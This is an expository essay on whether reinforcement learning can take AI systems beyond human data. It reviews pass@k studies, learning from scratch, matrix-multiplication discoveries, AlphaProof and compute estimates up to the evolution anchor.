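Another approach applies RL to ordinary pretraining text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which the model reasons before it predicts the next token and earns a reward if the prediction is right. Any text can then provide RL problems with known answers. Dong and colleagues report that predictions become steadily more accurate as training compute increases.

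Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, train the model to write a whole sentence instead. The model reads the preceding text, or the text on both sides of a gap, reasons about it and writes the missing sentence. A second language model judges whether the meaning matches the original. If the original is "The bridge closed because of the flood" and the model writes "Flooding forced the bridge to close", the reward is 1.

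This training is meant to teach the model the reasoning that connects one sentence to the next, which writers often leave out, but it takes a lot of compute. For each missing sentence, the model writes 8 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so it can generate 65,000 tokens to fill in perhaps 25, and the judge marks them only as right or wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the method on several small models. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, solved AIME 2024 problems in one attempt.

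| Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised examples of following instructions | 20.6% |
| The same, then rewards for predicting text | 27.2% |
| The same, then RL on problems with checked answers | 27.6% |
| The same, then both kinds of RL | 29.9% |

Rewarding the model for predicting text helped almost as much as ordinary RL on mathematics problems, and combining the two helped a little more. But the text data also included selected mathematics questions with answers, so the gain may not come entirely from ordinary web pages.

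Li and colleagues say their method removes the need for human annotation because nobody has to label the text, but it still uses human data at every stage. The base model learned from text, it learned to follow the instructions in a supervised stage, and the judge is another pretrained language model. The right answers are sentences from the web, mostly written by people, so the model still learns from human writing, though RL changes how it does so.

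### Small models described as "from scratch"

Children seem to learn language partly from consequences, since a request that nobody understands doesn't get them what they want. They also need much less language than models do. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) put a child's exposure at no more than 100 million words by age 12, compared with about 10 trillion for a large model. They wanted to know whether rewards for successful communication could explain some of this difference.

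The researchers set up a game with two models. A speaker reads a passage and summarises it. A listener sees only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The closer the listener's answer is to the correct one, the larger the speaker's reward. The speaker was a small network that started from random parameters, but the researchers first trained it on 70 million tokens of web text, and during RL they alternated between the game and the text. In another version, the speaker started fully pretrained.

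None of the experiments improved the speaker's grammar. When the researchers penalised long summaries, the speaker left out small words such as articles, as in a telegram, and still passed on the information. The reward depended on whether the listener could answer, which only partly required good grammar.

The researchers kept the listener unchanged during training because two models that learn together tend to drift away from human language, and a changing listener could adapt to the speaker's odd phrases. Bakhtin and colleagues described the same difficulty for cooperative games. To learn English from rewards, a model needs an environment that responds to English, either people or a program that has learned the language from people. So even a model trained without human examples could still get its language from human data through the reward.

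Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) also started with random parameters in *ZeroHero*. Their agents have between 5 and 50 million parameters, at least 80 times fewer than Qwen3-4B, and each specialises in one task, such as finding products in an online shop. An agent first imitates the successful attempts of its teacher, a much larger language model, and then improves through RL. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, the teacher averaged 12 per episode, while an agent with 5 million parameters reached 14.3 during RL. In the shop, the best agent succeeded 67.2% of the time in training, slightly less than its teacher's 70%.

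The demonstrations mattered a great deal. In one household task, the agent must ask questions about unclear instructions. Before any RL, an agent with 10 million parameters succeeded 5.2% of the time after imitating the smallest set of demonstrations and 67.2% of the time after imitating the largest. Sorokin and colleagues also developed a version of RL that periodically returns to the teacher's responses, because the game rewards good actions but does not directly correct the agent's language. No person wrote these demonstrations, but the teacher had learned from human text, so the agents learned indirectly from human data.

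Transformers can learn mainly by RL when the task doesn't involve human language. Sorokin and colleagues mention DART, a small transformer that learns to predict its environment and act in it. Such systems resemble DreamerV3 more than a chatbot, and their training wouldn't teach them what words mean.

### Starting with reward on artificial tasks

Han and colleagues propose getting around the difficulty by having models learn reasoning first and language later. They suspect that predicting text teaches a model superficial patterns, and that RL afterwards cannot fully undo this. In one test they described an unusual programming language with only eight commands and asked models to write simple programs in it. With one example in the prompt, five models wrote programs that printed a two-letter word at most 3% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through much more RL, managed 71%, but it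 sorted a list of five elements only 1% of the time. That suggests RL helped o1 reason in an unfamiliar setting, but o1 was also pretrained, so the test doesn't show that a model would do better without pretraining.

Their comparison in Go addresses the question more directly. On a small 9 × 9 board, one agent learned from scratch by RL. Another first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, then trained with RL and a penalty for departing from that imitation.

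| Opponent of the agent trained from scratch | Its win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then RL with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

Both RL agents had the same kind of network, which makes this a fairer comparison than AlphaGo Master against AlphaGo Zero. But the agent that started from human data did worse as the penalty got stronger, so the penalty may account for much of the difference. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with an unlimited budget, both agents could end up with the same optimal policy.

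They argue that language models need the penalty because RL otherwise finds nonsense that earns a high reward. That can happen when the judge is easy to fool. But R1-Zero's penalty coefficient was only 0.001, and its reference model was updated during training. Li and colleagues used no penalty. Coefficients from different systems aren't strictly comparable, but these cases suggest that a language model can go through a lot of RL without being held close to its starting point.

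A second experiment used Qwen 1.5B, a pretrained model, because training one from scratch was too difficult. The model had to pick which of several vectors was perpendicular to a given one.

| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 89% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |
| Imitation of bare answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |

Imitation taught the model to answer immediately, and during RL it no longer wrote out the steps that would have helped with new problems. Examples can damage later learning in this way, but these examples contained only questions and answers. In the parity study by Tsilivis and colleagues, examples that included the steps made RL possible. The result with question-and-answer examples is therefore evidence against leaving out the reasoning, more than against human data in general.

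For learning from scratch, Han and colleagues suggest artificial tasks with few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. With about 40,000 tokens to choose from, there are roughly 10^92 possible sequences of 20 tokens. With 10 symbols, there are 10^20, which is still too many to search blindly. A five-step task with 10 symbols has only 100,000 possible sequences. The model could start with such short tasks and move on to longer ones with more symbols as it improved.

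*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small world of this kind. It has an alphabet of 20 symbols and random rules for replacing a symbol with a short string, or the string with the symbol. If one rule turns A into BC, then AD can become BCD. A 12-layer transformer first learns to predict long chains of random rewriting steps. In the RL stage, it is given a start and a target, such as BCD and AD, and has to find a route between them. It is never shown the route used to construct the problem.

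The random chains teach the model which steps the rules allow, so RL doesn't have to discover the rules from rewards. The chains don't demonstrate how to reach a goal, and the training data contains no human text. A computer can generate unlimited pretraining data this way, which makes it a third option besides human data and reward alone. But the model learns only the artificial world and cannot use English.

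Han and colleagues propose transferring such reasoning to language by keeping the network's middle layers, replacing its input and output layers, and then training on language. They point out that models often benefit from training on code before ordinary text, and that even a random transformer can solve some algorithmic tasks when only its input and output layers are trained. Both findings make transfer plausible, but code is itself human data, and neither experiment tested reasoning learned from scratch by reward. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that artificial tasks may be too narrow to help with language, and that RL during pretraining may require too much compute as models grow. Even if the plan works, the finished model will have learned its words and facts from human text, though later in training than today's models do.

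## Does starting from human data limit what reinforcement learning can reach later?

Han and colleagues suspect that RL cannot fully undo habits learned from text. Silver has gone further, arguing that RL is the only way to create AI that could surpass human knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). Even if he is right, a system can still start from human data and use RL afterwards. Under the ideal conditions assumed in the policy-gradient proofs, both starting points have the same maximum performance, so human data could impose a lasting limit only through something those conditions leave out.

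### How a starting point could restrict later learning

Human data can limit later RL most simply by giving a useful action almost no probability, as in the base-model barrier. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call pretrained knowledge a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Without it, a language model would almost never earn a reward. But most responses far from what the model learned in pretraining are nonsense and earn nothing, so RL teaches the model to stay close to what it already does.

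A penalty for departing from the starting policy has a similar effect. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, the model did about as well on its first attempt but was much less likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. Developers can remove the penalty, so it need not restrict a system permanently.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These classifiers did worse on new images than ones trained on the whole dataset from random parameters. Sutton and his co-authors found a related problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) when they trained a network on one image task after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backprop counters this by resetting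 a few little-used units at a time. However, a system that learns from scratch also trains for a very long time, much of it on its own poor early attempts, so it could lose some of its ability to learn too.

Finally, developers may reward reasoning that people can read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so for DeepSeek-R1 Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In their test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. The loss might be larger for a system whose best reasoning doesn't fit into words, but a readability reward would restrict a system trained from scratch as well.

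### A model that believes the Earth is flat

Silver illustrates the danger with a language model trained on the writing of people who all believe the Earth is flat. The model would learn this belief, and RL would strengthen the belief if the same people graded the model's answers.

One reply is that a model able to run tests could correct the belief. Suppose it starts by giving a round Earth a probability of one in a million. It then measures shadows in distant cities and watches ships disappear over the horizon, and each result is ten times as likely if the Earth is round as if it is flat. If the results are independent, six of them make the two theories equally likely, and nine make a round Earth a thousand times as likely as a flat one.

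This works only if the model runs the tests and its reward depends on the results. A model rewarded for planning short sea voyages might never detect the error, whereas one that plans voyages around the world would keep predicting the wrong arrival times. Silver's example therefore strongly supports learning from real-world results rather than using human raters as the only source of reward. It gives weaker support for starting from nothing, because a learner with no assumptions about the Earth would need the same measurements and would first have to learn how to make them.

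### Counting successes over many attempts

For language models, researchers have tried to measure whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Their main tool is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a pass rate of p on each attempt,

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

To estimate it, they collect n attempts, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random group of k would include at least one of them:

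```
estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An invented example with two problems shows how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| | Before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Pass rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The model has become much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost its only route to solving problem B.

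Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They compared models before and after RL with a checkable reward, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with few attempts, but their starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model performed on new competition problems at different points in training.

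| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

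However, three of the six RL algorithms compared showed no drop at pass@256, scoring at most 0.6 points higher than the base model on the same new problems. The clearest decline came with continued training.

They also tested distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every number of attempts. So a network of that size could exceed the base model's pass@k when given more examples to imitate.

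### Lucky guesses

At high k, a model can get credit for guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model that writes careless reasoning and varied answers may benefit from this more than an RL model that keeps giving the same answer.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess would almost never pass every test.

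However, it is easy to misjudge whether reasoning is sound. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later uses 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the final answer, 73, is correct.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

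They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, responses with sound reasoning earn more reward on average, so RL makes them more likely. The explanation assumes the model already produces some sound reasoning, learned in pretraining. The stricter measure therefore weakens the evidence that RL reduces what a model can do, but it doesn't show that RL produces new ways of reasoning.

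### Longer training and unsolved problems

Most of these RL runs were short. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, regularly reset the reference model for its penalty. NVIDIA reported that this extended the range of problems the model could solve, especially on puzzles where the base model did badly.

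*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models problem by problem, mostly with thousands of attempts on each. The test was not fully independent, because three co-authors are affiliated with NVIDIA, but its results are less favourable to ProRL. ProRL's second version solved 48 problems that the base model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

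Chance alone can produce some gains and losses. If a problem's pass rate stays at 1 in 4,096, a model has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 4,096 attempts, so it could easily succeed before RL and fail afterwards. But chance should produce roughly equal numbers of each, and there were nearly four times as many losses as gains.

The results for individual puzzles were mixed:

- On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models reached 100%.
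- On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL was ahead on the first attempt, 28% to 4%, and behind after 1,024 attempts, 30% to 40%.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

So RL can extend the set of problems a model solves, though in this test it lost more problems than it gained. Wu and colleagues also compared RL with imitation of worked solutions, using the same base model and dataset. On the Minerva mathematics test, RL scored higher with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (66.9% versus 55.2%).

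*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects school-level competition problems that small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. If an RL model solves a problem its base model failed, that is a gain over the base model. ProRL's model and another RL model with 1.5 billion parameters did poorly. But at least one of two stronger OpenAI models could solve each problem, and those models also started from human text, so these failures can't be a limit of human data in general.

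The clearest example of RL succeeding where a base model had failed comes from an artificial task. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language, with puzzles that no model could have seen. A pretrained model with 4 billion parameters solved none of one type of puzzle in 128 attempts each. They then trained it in two stages:

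1. For about 100 steps, the model earned partial credit for each test its program passed. It still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely.
2. After that, only a complete solution earned a reward. For about 450 steps little changed, and then success rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Without the first stage, RL made no progress because every attempt received zero reward. The base model's failures were therefore a problem of exploration and reward, which a better reward solved. In the same study, the skill carried over to harder and recombined versions of the training tasks, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of idea.

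RL can also help a model solve long problems by practising short ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements compound because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as with the combination lock. If practice raises the chance of getting each step right from 70% to 95%, a model completes 20 steps in 36% of attempts instead of about one in 1,250, which can look like a new ability.

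### Where the lost solutions go

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can gain and lose abilities at the same time during RL. The model usually makes about eight attempts at each training problem. One success in eight suggests a pass rate of around 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can therefore hardly raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's most common solutions more dominant, and rare solutions to other problems may disappear.

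Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model began solving some of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Failing 256 times does not make a problem impossible for the model, because its pass rate could still be about 1%. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

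Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO makes no update when every attempt fails, but the modified version makes the failed responses less likely, which pushes the model toward other responses. A method built on this idea gives little or no weight to problems the model can already solve.

| AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
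| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Training focused on unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The test has 30 problems, so a 10-point difference is only three problems. On two other hard tests, the new method only kept pass@256 at about the base model's level, which ordinary RL did not do.

A model can sometimes still reach solutions that it seems to have lost. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses a number game in which a program can list every solution, such as every way to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. The paper measures the share of all valid solutions that a model found in 320 attempts per problem.

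| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| RL step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| RL step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

RL first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it, though the final model's range was still wider than that of the base model, which rarely answered in the right format. Most of the narrowing was in the choice of first operation. At the end of training, the model completed a solution with a given opening, such as "4 ×", in only 1.8% of attempts on its own. When the researchers supplied the opening, it did so in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 11.3% at step 50. The model had become better at completing these solutions even though it started them less often. Mixing some of its later layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions by 37% without lowering pass@1.

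Other results from 2026 also point to the training method:

- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training. In each, the model studied a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability and then went through RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.
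- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 checkpoints. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose too, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think RL only brought out what the model knew, because they found little change in how it represents mistakes.
- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that much of the advantage of its own method came from not losing problems that the base model could solve occasionally. It tested one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks.

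None of these studies includes a learner that started from scratch. They compare a pretrained model with itself after RL, so they can show that RL narrows the model's behaviour but not that human data is the cause. A system trained from scratch would also repeat the solutions that worked first and could stop trying others. The remedies that helped were partial credit, attention to unsolved problems and a few more demonstrations, and none required discarding pretraining.

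### Faster ways to multiply matrices

A more direct test of whether human data limits a system to human knowledge is whether the system can discover something people didn't know. Two DeepMind programs with different starting points both tried to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 instead of 64.

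AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues introduced in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), treats the search for faster multiplication methods as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes the calculation. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player one point. The game ends when only zeros are left, so the shortest game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. The network started with random parameters and was given no methods that people had found, although it also trained on artificial problems that a program had built from solutions chosen in advance.

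AlphaTensor found a method for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not improve on 49. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, it reduced the record from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95 by starting from AlphaTensor's solution. In 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole found a method with 93 that works for any kind of number, using a search with no neural network.

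AlphaEvolve (2025) starts from Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes. For matrix multiplication, these programs searched for methods that use fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For 5 × 5 matrices, it only matched the record of 93 multiplications. Mathematicians have since found a version of the 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

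Anyone can check the 48-step method by multiplying it out, so it refutes the idea that a system built on human text can't go beyond what people know. It is weaker evidence about Silver's claim that doing so requires RL, because AlphaEvolve learned by trial and error which programs worked but did not train Gemini on its successes.

The comparison doesn't settle which starting point can eventually reach better results. AlphaTensor's algorithm still uses fewer multiplications modulo 2, while AlphaEvolve's uses fewer for complex numbers. The two systems also differ in their search methods and compute, and are three years apart. The 5 × 5 record shows that a good search designed by people can matter more than the starting point.

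### From olympiad problems to new theorems

AlphaProof, which started from human proofs and generated a thousand times as many through RL, combines the two approaches. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest. For difficult problems, it first practised on many variations, and some solutions took up to three days. A second system solved a geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal.

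AlphaProof's result is good evidence that RL can take a system far beyond the proofs it started from. But people had already solved the olympiad problems, so the result could not show that such a system can add to human knowledge.

Language models have since produced results that their developers present as new. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that was not yet public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

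Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, which rule out gaps in the reasoning. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI acknowledges that manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors. One correct and new theorem would be enough to show that existing human knowledge is not a ceiling, so this conclusion does not require all 722 manuscripts to be correct and new.

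These results don't rule out that starting from human data limits how far reinforcement learning can go compared with learning from scratch. A system that had never read human mathematics might define different objects and find theorems that a pretrained model would be very unlikely to look for. The board game results don't settle the question either, because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero differed in more than their use of human games.

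Lean would allow a fairer test. Researchers could give two copies of the same network the same statements to prove, the same checker and the same RL budget, but pretrain only one on human text and proofs. The pretrained copy would almost certainly lead at first. If it then levelled off and the other copy overtook it, and neither more exploration nor a weaker penalty helped it catch up, that would be evidence of a lasting restriction.

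## What could present hardware pay for?

A test like the one in Lean would have to run until the two learning curves crossed, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. The amount of compute a developer can afford today is easier to estimate.

### The largest training runs

The largest training run with a published compute estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. The estimate is uncertain because xAI's statements are vague.

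Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of October 2026 would use between 3 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has confirmed a run of that size. Not every model follows the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model.

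### What $1.1 billion buys

Ineffable Intelligence's seed round is a convenient example of a budget for learning from scratch. The conversion from money to compute is

```
FLOP = dollars / (price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × (useful FLOP per second)
```

At $2 an hour, $1.1 billion pays for 550 million chip-hours on the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the total is about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the estimate for Grok 4.

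Both assumptions are generous for RL in late 2026. Two dollars an hour was a fair price for Grok 4, since Epoch AI assumed $1.90 to $2.20 in its estimate of 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. But rents have risen since. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on prices collected by Silicon Data, shows the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a smaller rise of 35% since January, using another provider's data. At the upper end, the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 from October for an H100 without a long contract, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

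The useful speed matters more. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the precision usual in training, and the example assumes 40% of that speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and only 5% to 20% for RL, because a model in RL spends much of its time generating responses. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. These figures are for the H800, which has the same maximum speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections, so they may be somewhat too low for other chips.

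| Price per chip-hour | Share of maximum speed | FLOP for $1.1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | 40% | 8 × 10^26 |
| $2.00 | 20% | 4 × 10^26 |
| $3.00 | 20% | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| $3.00 | 5% | 7 × 10^25 |
| $4.50 | 5% | 4 × 10^25 |

A company can't spend all its money on one training run, though. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Applying these shares to the middle row of the table gives Ineffable a final run of 2.5 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, before deducting salaries. That is at most a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, but about 80 to 200 times that of AlphaGo Zero's long run. Ineffable could therefore use far more compute than earlier experiments in learning from scratch, though less than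 the largest language models.

Besides its cash, Ineffable has the backing of Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment fund that offers it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Ineffable had chosen it as "preferred cloud partner" and would use one of its largest clusters of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips. Neither company gave the cluster's size or price, so the H100 figures above are only a rough guide to what Ineffable will get. Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google, confirms that Google and NVIDIA also invested in the seed round. Part of the money therefore comes from the companies that will supply the computers.

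### From FLOP to attempts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL stage used 101,000 GPU-hours for 5.3 million responses. At $3 an hour, this $1.1 billion would buy about 3,600 times as many hours, enough for 19 billion responses from a model of that size. If an untrained model succeeded at a task once in 10^12 attempts, the chance that at least one of those responses earned a reward would be only about 2%.

Nineteen billion is also close to the 16 billion episodes calculated earlier for filling an 8-billion-parameter model with information. But the 16 billion figure assumed a pass rate of 50%, which an untrained network would not have.

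Smaller networks and simpler tasks need much less compute per attempt. With 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and 2.6 million FLOP per attempt, a learner could make 10^20 attempts, enough to open the 20-step combination lock by random guessing. Each further step takes ten times as many attempts. If better hardware and bigger budgets together increased compute fivefold a year, the longest lock that random guessing can open would grow by only 0.7 steps a year. The same growth would add 2.3 steps a year for a learner that already picks the right digit half the time, and 15 for one that picks it 90% of the time. More compute therefore widens the range of feasible tasks much faster for a learner with some prior knowledge, unless the learner from scratch can get feedback along the way.

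Starting from human data is cheap by comparison. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took roughly 2 to 3 million GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, which would cost $6 million to $9 million at $3 an hour, less than 1% of Ineffable's seed round. The company could pay for such a model and still spend nearly all of the round on RL. Its decision not to makes sense only if human data does lasting harm or if the company wants to find out whether it does.

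### The evolution anchor

A few billion dollars would be very little if a system had to repeat the work of evolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated what that would take in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report about when AI might transform the economy. Cotra called the estimate the evolution anchor and built it from two rough guesses:

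```
time since the first neurons:               ~10^16 seconds (about a billion years)
computation by all nervous systems at once: ~10^25 FLOP per second
product:                                    ~10^41 FLOP
```

Most of the 10^25 comes from very small animals. It corresponds to something like 10^21 worm-sized nervous systems at 10,000 FLOP per second each.

A human childhood seems to take far less computation than evolution did. Cotra's "lifetime anchor" assumes a brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Ineffable's seed money could pay for many times that, even on the pessimistic rows of the table. Silver's example of a baby picking up toys leaves out the computation that produced the baby's brain, which would be 10^17 times larger than the lifetime figure if it really required all of evolution's computation.

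The anchor is an estimate from biology, not a measurement of RL. It has no learning curve or pass rate and doesn't show how a particular algorithm improves with compute. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in the final forecast, which also included anchors with much lower compute requirements.

There are good reasons to think 10^41 is too high. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and most of the nervous systems in the total belonged to animals whose survival depended on other things. Evolution was also a very inefficient way to learn, because an animal may make millions of decisions, but natural selection responds mainly to how many offspring it leaves, and nearly everything it learned dies with it. An RL algorithm can update a network after each batch of episodes, and its designers can choose tasks that reward reasoning from the beginning. AlphaGo Zero needed less than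 10^23 FLOP for superhuman Go because its designers had supplied a suitable network, the rules and a search method.

Other considerations suggest that the anchor is too low. It includes only the computation inside nervous systems, but simulating evolution would also require modeling bodies, food, weather and everything else the animals could touch. No one knows how much of that detail is necessary.

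Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. If evolution produces intelligent life on only one in a million suitable planets, a designer who copied the process would expect to run it a million times, which would raise the compute estimate from 10^41 to 10^47. Shulman and Bostrom point to evidence that can reduce this worry. For example, octopuses and crows evolved impressive problem-solving separately from the human line, so at least those abilities didn't depend on a single lucky accident. But this evidence can't show the same for the last steps to human intelligence, which happened only once.

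### How long would fivefold growth take?

Going from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP requires a factor of 2 × 10^14. At fivefold growth a year, this takes

```
log(2 × 10^14) / log(5) = 14.3 / 0.70 = about 20 years
```

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* tracks several rates that could apply if the current one ends.

| What grows | Rate per year | Years to 10^41 FLOP |
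| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute of leading training runs | 5 times | 20 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 36 |
| Chip performance per dollar, with constant spending | 1.49 times | 83 |

Training compute almost certainly can't keep growing fivefold a year for 20 years, because most of that growth comes from spending more. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run would in about ten years cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. That run would use about 4 × 10^33 FLOP, and the anchor is 26 million times larger.

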